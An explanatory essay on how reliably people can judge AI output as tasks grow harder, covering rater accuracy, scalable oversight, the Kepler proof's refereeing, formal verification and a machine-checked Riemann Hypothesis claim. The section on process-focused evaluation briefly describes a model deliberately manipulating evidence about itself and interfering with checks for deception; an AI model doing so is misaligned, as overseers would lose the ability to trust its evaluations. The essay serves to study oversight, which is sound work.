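# How well people can judge AI work as tasks grow harder, and what follows for oversight

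## What it takes to check an answer

People supervise artificial intelligence (AI) largely by reading a model's answer, program or plan and deciding whether it is good. This works as long as they can tell good work from bad. Almost anyone can check a short sum, but few people can check a long proof, a large program or a new research result, and those who can need a lot of time and still make mistakes. Researchers who work on AI oversight study how often people misjudge work as it gets harder, and what could help them judge it better.

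Developers rely on human judgement both before and after they release a model. They pay people to write or grade example answers, then use their work to train the model. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model towards the answers that human judges prefer. When developers test a model before release, people have to write the questions, settle the right answers and decide what counts as dangerous behaviour. After release, engineers review code that the model wrote, and staff check actions that a monitoring system flagged.

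Other AI models now do part of this grading, because people are slow and expensive. But somebody still has to decide whether the AI grader grades well, and Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". To measure how good that judgement is, they had paid online raters answer 3,957 questions of the sort overseers face, such as whether an AI agent's plan is safe or whether a model is lying. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet, working alone, was right 65.3% of the time. These figures are for hard questions, because the researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model had scored below 70%.

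The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) puts the comparable share at 8.9% for a different mix of tasks. These shares are small, but they give some reason to keep people in the process even where a model scores higher on average.

### Right and wrong verdicts

A *judge*, or evaluator, decides whether an AI's answer is good. The judge is usually a person, but sometimes a weaker model stands in for one. To measure a judge's reliability, a researcher needs the *ground truth*, which is the correct verdict on each answer, known independently of that judge.

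Outside mathematics and games, the ground truth often comes from better judges. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online raters check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and compared their verdicts with "golden" labels from high-quality human raters. Single raters matched the golden label 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote matched it 80.6%. Shi and colleagues admitted a dataset to their study if at least 90% of its labels were correct, so a flawless judge could score as low as 90% on it.

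A *specification* is the exact statement of what an answer has to achieve. Most tasks, unlike multiplication problems, do not come with one. A judge can apply a specification correctly and still approve bad work if the specification is incomplete. For example, if the specification for a program that sorts a list of names is only that no name in the output is out of order, a program that deletes every name meets it.

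A judge who accepts a wrong answer has produced a false positive, and a judge who rejects a correct answer has produced a false negative. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as right; the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. An overall accuracy figure mixes the two, and they can move in opposite directions. In one of the datasets that Shi and colleagues used, unaided raters recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. With two kinds of AI assistance, raters recognised 81.2% and 84.9% of them, while their accuracy on safe plans went up. If accepting a plan as safe counts as a positive, the false-positive rate rose from about 10% to about 19% and 15%. (The comparison was observational, so it does not establish that the assistance caused the rise.)

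What an overseer usually wants to know is how far to trust an answer that the judge has accepted. That depends on the judge, and it also depends on how many of the answers were correct to begin with. Take a judge who accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and hand over 1,000 answers:

| Situation | Correct answers | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
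|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Hard task, same judge | 200 | 190 | 160 | 54% |
| Hard task, judge accepts 60% of wrong answers | 200 | 190 | 480 | 28% |

The judge is the same in the first two rows, but the model gets fewer answers right in the second, so the judge sees four times as many wrong answers and accepts four times as many of them. In the third row, the wrong answers are also harder to spot, and most of the answers the judge accepts are wrong.

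Difficulty therefore hurts twice, and the two effects multiply. If a fraction c of all answers is correct, and the judge accepts a fraction t of the correct answers and a fraction f of the wrong ones, then the odds that an accepted answer is right are

c/(1 − c) × t/f

On the easy task, the odds that an accepted answer is right are 4 × 4.75, or 19 to 1. On the hard task, the first factor drops to 1/4 and the odds to about 1.2 to 1. If f also rises to 60%, the second factor drops from 4.75 to about 1.6 and the odds to about 0.4 to 1. For an accepted answer on the hard task to be as trustworthy as one on the easy task, the judge could accept no more than one in 80 wrong answers.

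Overall accuracy can stay high even when a judge's acceptances become unreliable. The judge in the second row is still right on 83% of all verdicts, against 92% on the easy task, because most of the answers are wrong and the judge rejects most of those. But an answer that this judge accepts is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

The numbers in the table are invented. There is some evidence that real judges do weaken in this way. Jain and colleagues singled out the 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker was least sure of itself. The human majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, down from 80.6% on the whole set. (The AI fell much further, from 87.7% to 60.5%.)

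### The problem of scalable oversight

The field's name for this problem, *scalable oversight*, dates from 2016, when it referred mainly to the time it takes people to evaluate a system's work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that should clean an office well enough to satisfy a user who spends a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and those signs do not perfectly track what the user wants.

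Two years later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind turned to work too complicated for a person to judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguished between tasks people can do, tasks they can only judge, and tasks they cannot even judge. For the hardest tasks, it proposed that two models argue against each other before a human judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of work "beyond human scale". It proposed that a person split a hard question into parts, let copies of the current model answer them, and train the model on the combined answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training systems in stages. People would first train assistants for narrow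 jobs, such as summarising a plot or checking the prose, and then use them to grade a more capable system that writes whole novels.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed with the research, and it now covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge reliably unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) still includes the older concern, the cost of frequent human evaluation, along with the complexity of what people have to evaluate. Jain and colleagues use the name "amplified oversight" instead, because "scalable" can also suggest just overseeing a large number of inputs.

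A larger budget can pay for expensive checking, but it may not help when evaluators lack the ability to judge the work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers a giant team of casual online workers trying to evaluate a new piece of string theory. He doubts they could do it, even if the job were split into many sub-tasks and AI systems debated the relevant points for them. He adds that human string theorists might be in the same position if AI systems produced superhuman string theory.

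Hopes for oversight rest heavily on an assumption stated by Leike and colleagues that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The difference in effort is called the *verification–generation gap*. A standard example is finding a round trip on a road map that visits every town exactly once. With known methods, the time needed to find such a trip can grow exponentially with the number of towns, while checking a proposed trip takes one pass through its list of towns.

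Checking an answer can also be as hard as finding it. Leike and colleagues name yes-or-no questions as an exception. If a model replies only that such a round trip exists, the judge has to solve the problem to check the reply. They propose asking for an explanation as well, which works perfectly here because the trip itself is the explanation. This works less well for a long proof, which is already an explanation but may still rely on knowledge that few readers have. Leike and colleagues also list machine code, a corporate computer network, and a new gene in an ecosystem, where the effects show up late, as outcomes that users struggle to evaluate. They were more optimistic about research papers, reasoning that peer reviewers routinely assess them and that assessing a result is often much easier than getting it.

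### Judging an answer and judging its maker

A judge who cannot follow an answer can still examine what produced it. Carlsmith calls this *process-focused* evaluation, while examining the work itself is *output-focused* evaluation. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader could work through its claims, but most people would look instead at the reputation of the professors who wrote it and at the peer review.

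In practice, people tend to judge an answer partly by inspecting it and partly by what they know about whoever produced it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes an alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unlikely to have been able to invent such a story. If the suspect could easily have invented it, the same story would be very weak evidence. Similarly, a code reviewer may be good enough to catch honest mistakes but still miss a bug that the programmer hid on purpose, so the reviewer also needs some idea of what the programmer was trying to do. Human colleagues often have that evidence about each other. It is harder to get for an AI model, so reviewers have to rely more on inspecting the output.

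Process-focused evaluation of a model relies largely on generalisation. People study how the model behaves on problems they can check, and infer how it will behave on problems they cannot. If they can grade physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train the model on level 1, see how well it does on level 2, and treat that as evidence about level 3. Carlsmith points out that this inference fails if the model deliberately manipulates the evidence about itself. Looking inside the model for signs of deception might help, though a capable enough model might interfere with that too.

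Judging which of two systems is more capable is a different task from judging whether a given answer is right, and it is sometimes much easier. Irving and colleagues observe that an amateur Go player can estimate which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves, but the rules determine who won, and the winner is probably the stronger player.

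One game is thin evidence, and chess players have long used a method for combining many. The *Elo rating*, which the chess master Arpad Elo devised, gives each player a number such that the gap between two numbers predicts how often the stronger player wins. If draws are left aside, a win probability p corresponds to a gap of

400 · log10(p/(1 − p))

Two players with even odds have the same rating. A player who wins 64% of the time is rated 100 points above the opponent, one who wins 76% of the time is rated 200 points above, and a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. Predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change them.

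Public rankings of chatbots apply similar arithmetic to votes. Voters see two models' answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better. Unlike Go, this contest has no rules that settle who won, so the rating depends on how well voters judge the answers. Suppose model A gives the better answer in 90% of pairs, which ought to put it 382 points ahead of model B. If voters recognise the better answer only 60% of the time, whichever model wrote it, A wins 58% of the votes (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) and its lead shrinks to 56 points. A few hundred votes would still show that A is ahead, but anyone who took the 56 points at face value would think A was only slightly better. If voters could not tell the answers apart at all, the lead would vanish.

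A system's safety is harder to judge than its strength, because no contest can settle it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that developers cannot put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. They have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, and combine many pieces of evidence. The errors in that evidence may be correlated, because the studies share methods and assumptions and because the AI agents that carry them out may be copies of one model. Three checks that each miss a fault one time in five will all miss it only one time in 125 if their errors are independent, but one time in five if they always miss the same faults.

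Weak judges thus raise two questions, and answering one doesn't settle the other. Can training, testing and review still catch enough of the wrong answers for oversight to work? And can AI systems get better while the people who rate them notice little or nothing?

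## Checking a multiplication and refereeing the Kepler proof

Judges are most reliable with arithmetic. Anyone who knows long multiplication can check the claim that 4,871 × 3,926 = 19,123,546 by redoing it. The four lines of working are 29,226, 97,420, 4,383,900 and 14,613,000, and they add up to the claimed figure. Anyone who doubts their own working can swap the two numbers and multiply again, or use a calculator. If people who worked separately all get the same eight digits, they are very unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

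### Checks that cost less than the calculation

Another check is an old shortcut called casting out nines. You add up the digits of a number, then the digits of the result, until one digit is left. The digits of 4,871 and of 3,926 both add up to 20, which reduces to 2. Since 2 × 2 = 4, the digits of the product should reduce to 4, and they do (they add up to 31, and 3 + 1 = 4). The method works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number and its digit sum always leave the same remainder.

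If the digits don't match, the answer is wrong, but a match doesn't prove it right, because any error that is a multiple of 9 passes the test. About one in nine wrong answers would pass if people made mistakes at random, but their mistakes aren't random, and some kinds always pass. Swapping two digits, as in 19,123,456, leaves the digit sum unchanged. Forgetting to shift a line of the working, so that 97,420 is written as 9,742, gives 19,035,868, whose digits also reduce to 4. A similar test with elevens, which alternately adds and subtracts the digits, catches both of these slips. Only errors divisible by 99 pass both tests.

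In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check for multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, that has no blind spot of this kind. Multiplying two tables A and B with n rows and n columns each takes n³ multiplications by the school method. To test whether AB = C, the checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, works out Br, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with Cr. The checker never multiplies A by B, so a round takes about 3n² steps. For tables with 1,000 rows, that is three million steps instead of a billion.

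A correct C always passes, and a wrong C fails at least half the time. Suppose C has a single wrong entry, in column 7. The test catches it if the seventh number in r is 1 and misses it if that number is 0. If a row has several wrong entries, including one in column 7, they could cancel each other out. But whatever the other numbers in r are, at most one of the two choices for the seventh makes the errors in that row cancel. After 20 rounds, with a new random r each time, a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing them all, and the whole test takes about 6% as much computation as the original calculation.

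This guarantee covers every wrong answer, including one from somebody who knows the test and wants to cheat. A cheat can get a wrong answer past a judge who casts out nines by making it off by a multiple of 9. In Freivalds's test, the cheat can't tailor the answer to r, because the checker picks r after seeing the answer.

### Twelve referees and one proof

The Kepler conjecture says that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, where the balls fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. The astronomer Johannes Kepler asserted this in 1611. The mathematician Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It ran to more than 250 pages over several papers and came with three gigabytes of computer code and data. They argued that any counterexample would have to contain a cluster of balls in one of about 5,000 patterns, and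 then used a computer to rule out the patterns one by one.

Hales submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*. Most journals send a paper to one to three referees, but the editor Robert MacPherson appointed twelve, under Gábor Fejes Tóth of the Rényi Institute in Budapest. They ran seminars on the proof for whole academic years. There was far too much code to read line by line, so they tested it for consistency, reconstructed the thinking behind each step and studied the assumptions built into the programs. After about four years Fejes Tóth reported that they were 99% certain it was right. They had found no errors but could not certify the proof. MacPherson told Hales that they never would, because "they have run out of energy".

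Hales (2024) reports in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the *Annals* published a version of the proof in 2005 and that the full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. Henry Cohn, an editor of the journal that later published the computer-checked version, says in *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017) that the referees thought the proof "seemed to work" but lacked the time and energy to verify all of it.

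Most mathematicians already believed the conjecture, and the proof was supposed to remove the remaining doubt, so 99% certainty fell short, though it would be a very good result in many sciences. The figure was the referees' overall impression after they had checked many parts and found them sound, not a count. They also had a reason for caution, because another journal had published a 100-page proof of the same conjecture by Wu-Yi Hsiang in 1993, and Hales had published counterexamples to Hsiang's proof.

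### What makes a proof harder to check

Long multiplication shows every step on the page, but an *informal proof*, which is one written for human readers, omits routine steps that readers are expected to know. According to *Accepted proofs* (2023), a referee who has seen a type of argument before may also skip steps, checking only the places where experience suggests trouble. The assumptions behind this habit are "usually true but perhaps not always". When Hales rewrote the Kepler proof in more formal terms, he included some of what the papers had left out. The text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000.

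Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products and some addition. In a proof with many more steps, even a very careful referee is likely to miss something. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of containing an error that the referee overlooks. The chance that at least one error gets through is then 63%.

The judge also needs to know more. Checking the multiplication requires only the times tables. The referees of the Kepler proof needed to know geometry, optimisation theory and computer arithmetic that tracks rounding errors, and to understand how Hales and Ferguson had used them all. Hales may have been the only person who had the whole proof in mind. He told Nautilus in *The Elegance of a Stupid Question* that he had been "holding all the details of the proof" in his head for years.

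Even if every step is right, the steps may not fit together. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. Kempe set aside one country with at most five neighbours, coloured the rest of the map, and then put the country back. The hard case is a country whose five neighbours use all four colours. To free a colour, Kempe took a connected patch of, say, red and yellow countries and swapped those colours throughout it, which never gives neighbouring countries the same colour.

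In the hard case he needed two such swaps. Each was safe on its own, because a chain of countries in other colours separated the patch from the neighbour whose colour had to stay the same. A referee who checked the swaps separately would have approved both. But the first swap can recolour part of the chain that makes the second one safe. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which this happens, so that the two swaps together leave neighbouring countries with the same colour.

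Testing the conclusion would not have exposed Kempe's error either, because the theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer, so nobody could have found a map that needs five colours. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) counts Kempe's proof among the fatally flawed proofs of results that mathematicians later proved correctly, and adds that publication in a refereed journal does not guarantee correctness. Peter Guthrie Tait's rival proof of 1880 also had a gap, which, like Kempe's error, took eleven years to find.

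Another advantage of arithmetic, which proofs mostly lack, is that a second person can do the work without seeing the first person's answer and then compare the two. If a second mathematician proves the same theorem by another route, this supports the theorem but is not evidence that the first proof is correct. A referee follows the author's route and can easily miss the same error. Hales and Ferguson each wrote their own programs for the hardest calculations and compared the results to find bugs. They could not do the same for the hundreds of pages of argument for why these were the right calculations.

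### The formal proof

In January 2003 Hales announced a project called Flyspeck that would replace the referees with a computer. It would produce a *formal proof*, which *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) defines as one in which every logical inference has been checked, all the way back to the axioms of mathematics. People write such proofs with a program called a proof assistant. Inside it, a small program called the *kernel* accepts or rejects each logical step, so errors elsewhere in the software cannot let a bad step through. Flyspeck mostly used an assistant called HOL Light, whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long. (Lean, a newer assistant, also leaves the checking to a kernel.)

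The team finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of proof. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours. The hardest calculations took another 5,000 processor-hours, and other groups repeated them with the same results. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that they corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant error they found was in the original proof of the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part. They also found a bug in one of the original programs. It had done no harm in 1998, but it caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two of the patterns it had to rule out.

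The referees were therefore right about the theorem, but they had missed a mistake in the text. Nobody can say for certain whether the 1998 proof is otherwise sound. Hales and colleagues point out that the project never verified the original, because Hales had thoroughly reorganised the argument for the computer.

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a given statement, and people still have to decide whether that statement is the right one. With the multiplication there is hardly any room for doubt. The formal version of the Kepler conjecture mentions neither oranges nor density. It represents a packing by the centres of its balls, each of radius 1, and says that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains at most

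πr³/√18 + cr²

of these centres. The first term is the number of balls that would fill 74% of the sphere. The second allows for irregularities at the edge, which matter less and less as the sphere grows.

The order of the words is crucial. If the statement had said "for every packing and every r there is a number c", c could be different for each packing and each r, and anyone could prove the statement in a line by choosing c large enough each time. The kernel would accept that proof because it is correct, even though the statement it proves is worthless. One reader of the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) commented that people who don't know Lean don't know what they have formalised when an AI writes the code, because there are many trivial ways to get a definition wrong.

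People also had to inspect the connections between parts of Flyspeck. Two parts of the project defined planar graphs (graphs that can be drawn without crossing lines) differently, and the team had to prove that the definitions were compatible. The patterns were classified in another proof assistant, Isabelle, and someone translated the resulting theorem by hand into HOL Light, where it counts as an assumption. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link" in the project. *Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018) notes that the formal proof also spent three years with referees, which is perhaps unsurprising. Still, a few definitions and one translated theorem are much less to read than the original proof's 300 pages and three gigabytes.

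### How well people judge short proofs

People misjudge even proofs that fit on a page, so size alone may not explain the referees' trouble. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Selden and Selden interviewed eight American undergraduates who were studying mathematics or training to teach it. Each read four arguments written by other students, all meant to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The students' first verdicts were no better than chance, though they improved when the interviewers had them reread the arguments. One of the four arguments was correct but proved only the converse, that if 3 divides n, then 3 divides n². Selden and Selden concluded that such students attend to surface features, and that their ability to recognise a proof may be weaker than they or their teachers realise. With eight students and one theorem, the study cannot give a reliable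 error rate.

The Seldens expected research mathematicians, unlike these students, to show "remarkably uniform agreement", but they did not test any. Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians decide whether arguments were valid. When they doubted a step, they sometimes built a rigorous argument for it and sometimes tried an example, accepting the step if the example worked. Trying examples is quick and usually gives the right answer, but a few examples would probably not have revealed Kempe's error, which shows up only on certain maps.

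In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Matthew Inglis and colleagues directly tested whether mathematicians agree on which proofs are valid. They sent 109 research mathematicians a short argument from undergraduate calculus and asked whether it was a valid proof. Roughly a quarter accepted it and the rest rejected it. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

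The experts could all see the same lines, but they disagreed about how much justification a step needs before the argument counts as a proof. The quarter therefore can't be read as a false-positive rate, which would require an agreed ground truth. Two competent people who disagree about a multiplication will soon find out who made the mistake, but these mathematicians could have understood each other perfectly and still disagreed. A formal proof settles how much justification is needed by fixing the standard in advance.

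### Short certificates

Complexity theory, which studies how the effort of solving a problem grows with its size, has an exact definition of "easy to check". *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, a piece of text that a computer can use to confirm the answer in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The round trip through every town on a road map is such a certificate. *P* is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most researchers believe that P is smaller than NP, which would mean that some answers are quick to check and slow to find, but nobody has proved it.

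Formal proofs are a good example of this. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check the proof in one pass, looking back only at the lines each step uses. The work grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length, or at worst as a modest power of it. But deciding whether a statement has any proof within a given length is as hard as any problem in NP, if the permitted length counts as part of the size of the question.

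All this measures the effort against the length of the *formal* proof, which can be enormous. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* explains the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. For Kepler, the formal proof has half a million lines and the human one has about 300 pages, or some 1,700 lines per page. There is also no general way to tell from a statement how long its shortest proof will be. If a program could calculate an upper limit on that length, it could try every proof up to the limit and so decide whether any given statement has a proof. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this.

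The *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), a result from the early 1990s, greatly reduces how much a checker has to read. It shows that a computer can rewrite any formal proof in a format that is only polynomially longer and that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no proof within the length limit, anything submitted as one fails at least half the time, and the checker can make a mistake as unlikely as they want by repeating the test.

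This would not work with an ordinary proof. If one line in half a million is wrong, reading 20 random lines finds it once in 25,000 attempts. The special format spreads every part of the proof over the whole text, so a single flaw shows up almost everywhere. The format would not have helped the *Annals* referees, though, because somebody has to write the formal proof before a computer can convert it, and writing it took 20 work-years. The checker also still has to know that the statement being proved is the right one.

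Many questions have no known short certificate. A route proves that a round trip exists, but nobody knows a short text that would always prove that none exists. Claims that something holds in *every* case tend to lack short certificates. A single packing denser than Kepler's would have refuted the conjecture, but confirming it meant ruling out infinitely many packings. "This program has no security hole" has the same form, and so does "White can force a win from this position", where a certificate would have to contain a reply to every possible move by Black. A checker who can ask the prover random questions, rather than only read a text, can confirm answers to a much larger class of questions, called PSPACE. The proposal for AI debate builds on this result.

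### Is checking easier than producing?

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives everyday examples of the verification–generation gap. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Engineers spend years writing the code behind a site like Instagram, but any user can tell whether it works. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

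A formal proof meets the first four of these conditions, while a 300-page informal proof meets at most the first, which helps explain why AI developers like proof assistants. Wei claims that checking is easier than doing only for some tasks. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei adds that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a good set of test cases, can make checking easier, though someone has to make sure the key is correct.

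John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, thinks the intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one comes from looking at NP problems. The answers to these problems are easy to check by definition, so they don't show that checking is easier in general. As a counterexample, he notes that it is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

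One reply was that a judge doesn't need to handle every program. If it is unclear whether a program stops, the judge can send it back and ask for one where the answer is obvious. The judge could also require the producer to supply the reason along with the answer. For example, it is very hard to recover two large primes from their product alone, but if the producer supplies the primes as well, the judge can check them with one easy multiplication.

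Wentworth answered that sending work back is a weak defence against an adversary, who will look for work that seems fine but isn't. He argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure, and that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. The same critic conceded that it is very hard to confirm that arbitrary code is secure, but said a *particular* hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it. A person could therefore have a second AI search for holes and judge only the ones it reports. Another reader objected that people still wouldn't know when the last hole was gone.

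The critic had also looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious code and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, since nobody would notice the tricks that were too good to recognise. That seems too pessimistic where later events can expose the flaw. If an attacker breaks into a system, the hole was real, whether or not the reviewers had understood the explanation. No such event exposes a false proof of a true theorem, as Kempe's readers found.

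Wentworth is right that there is no general law here, and his critic is right that a judge who can refuse unclear work is in a much better position. The Kepler case shows how much work it can take to satisfy such a judge. MacPherson asked for a clearer manuscript, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it. By Hales's account, he worked on the proof with all his energy from January 1994 to August 1998, and Ferguson joined him for much of that time, so they probably spent less than ten work-years on it. Making the proof checkable then took about 20 work-years. The comparison is rough, because the Flyspeck team also built general libraries and improved the argument, but a complete check of this proof took more work than discovering it. Once the formal proof existed, anyone with enough computing time could repeat the check.

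AI has since made this conversion much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had turned a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, The Indian Express reported.

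## A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis checked only by machine

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he had, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. He released the proof as Lean code, without a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) gives its size as 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. Reading a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. A day later, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct.

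Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It is about the zeta function, which for any complex number s with a real part above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For other values of s the sum doesn't settle on a value, but complex calculus allows exactly one way to extend the function to every point except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. It is also zero at infinitely many other points, and the hypothesis is that all of these have real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to any limit stays as close as possible to a known estimate.

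Readers could check little of the argument from the note, which describes it only in fragments. Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. In a footnote quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he warned that his account of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". He also wrote that a prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, but said on X three days later that the page count was a joke. He added that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reported.

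A referee would normally hold all this against a proof. Anthropic had also gone public the day before, so it had an obvious interest in good news. But the people who checked the Lean files did not rely on anything Alpöge wrote in English, and the joke did not affect their verdict.

### The checks, one by one

Volunteers first compiled the archive by having Lean process every file. During compilation, a part of Lean called the elaborator runs *tactics*, small programs that search for proof steps, and fills in details the author left out. It then passes the completed proof to the kernel. Maier reports that, as of the morning of 22 November, the whole archive had compiled without errors. The Mathlib files it used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had slipped an altered definition into a private copy of the library.

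Lean is also a programming language, so compiling a stranger's proof means running their code, which could delete files or interfere with the checking. The volunteers therefore compiled the archive again in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, and got the same result.

A file can compile even if the proof has gaps. An author can write the word `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean will compile the file with only a warning. An author can also declare a new axiom, even the theorem itself. A text search found no `sorry`, no new axioms and none of the shortcuts that bypass the kernel. Lean can also list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used in other files. Alpöge's five main theorems (the hypothesis itself and four versions for related functions) depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two are rules about when two things count as equal, and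 the third is the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use routinely.

Even the list of axioms can be wrong, because code that runs during compilation can tamper with Lean's record of what it has proved. Rute (2025) started a discussion among Lean users, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, in which Niels Voss collected past incidents. In 2023 Jannis Limperg built a "proof" of a contradiction that left no trace in the list of axioms. Sebastian Ullrich then suggested a program that would have Lean recheck compiled proofs without rerunning the code that produced them. Lean's own checker rechecked every file in Alpöge's archive this way and accepted them all. Some of his code uses tactics that skip the elaborator's usual checks, so for those parts the kernel was the only safeguard.

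The kernel is also a program, and it has had bugs. In May 2025 Mario Carneiro, while writing a second kernel called lean4lean, found a bug that could have let a false proof through. The developers have since fixed it. For the Riemann proof, the volunteers ran lean4lean and three other independent kernels (nanoda, con-leche and con-ron), and all four accepted it. Different programmers wrote these kernels, partly in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

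But all these kernels apply the same logical rules, so a flaw in those rules could cause errors in all of them. Con-leche and con-ron offer some protection, because they come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. The newsletter Understanding AI concludes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. The proof would also have to trigger those bugs, which is hard to imagine happening by accident.

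By this point, the volunteers knew that Alpöge had proved *something*. To find out whether it was the Riemann Hypothesis, they used a tool called Comparator. It takes a short file, written by someone the checkers trust, that states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. For this problem, the file could be as short as this:

```lean
import Mathlib
theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
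```

Comparator then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly this statement, with every word in it defined as in the trusted file. In December 2025, Rute complained that Lean had no clear notion of correctness when someone might be trying to cheat. He called Comparator a beta version at best and didn't know whether anyone used it. Eleven months later, Alpöge's theorems passed the comparison with Mathlib's statements in two separate tools.

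### What happened after the first two days

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint announcement, which certifies both the proof and the statement it proves. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who documented the checks on a public page, told Scientific American that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero".

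By the next morning, Lean's default kernel and a stricter "paranoid" version had not finished checking the proof as a single exported file, although Lean's checker had already accepted it file by file. The kernel stage of the official Comparator run was also unfinished. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, had said he was waiting for it. Later news reports don't include the outcome of these runs.

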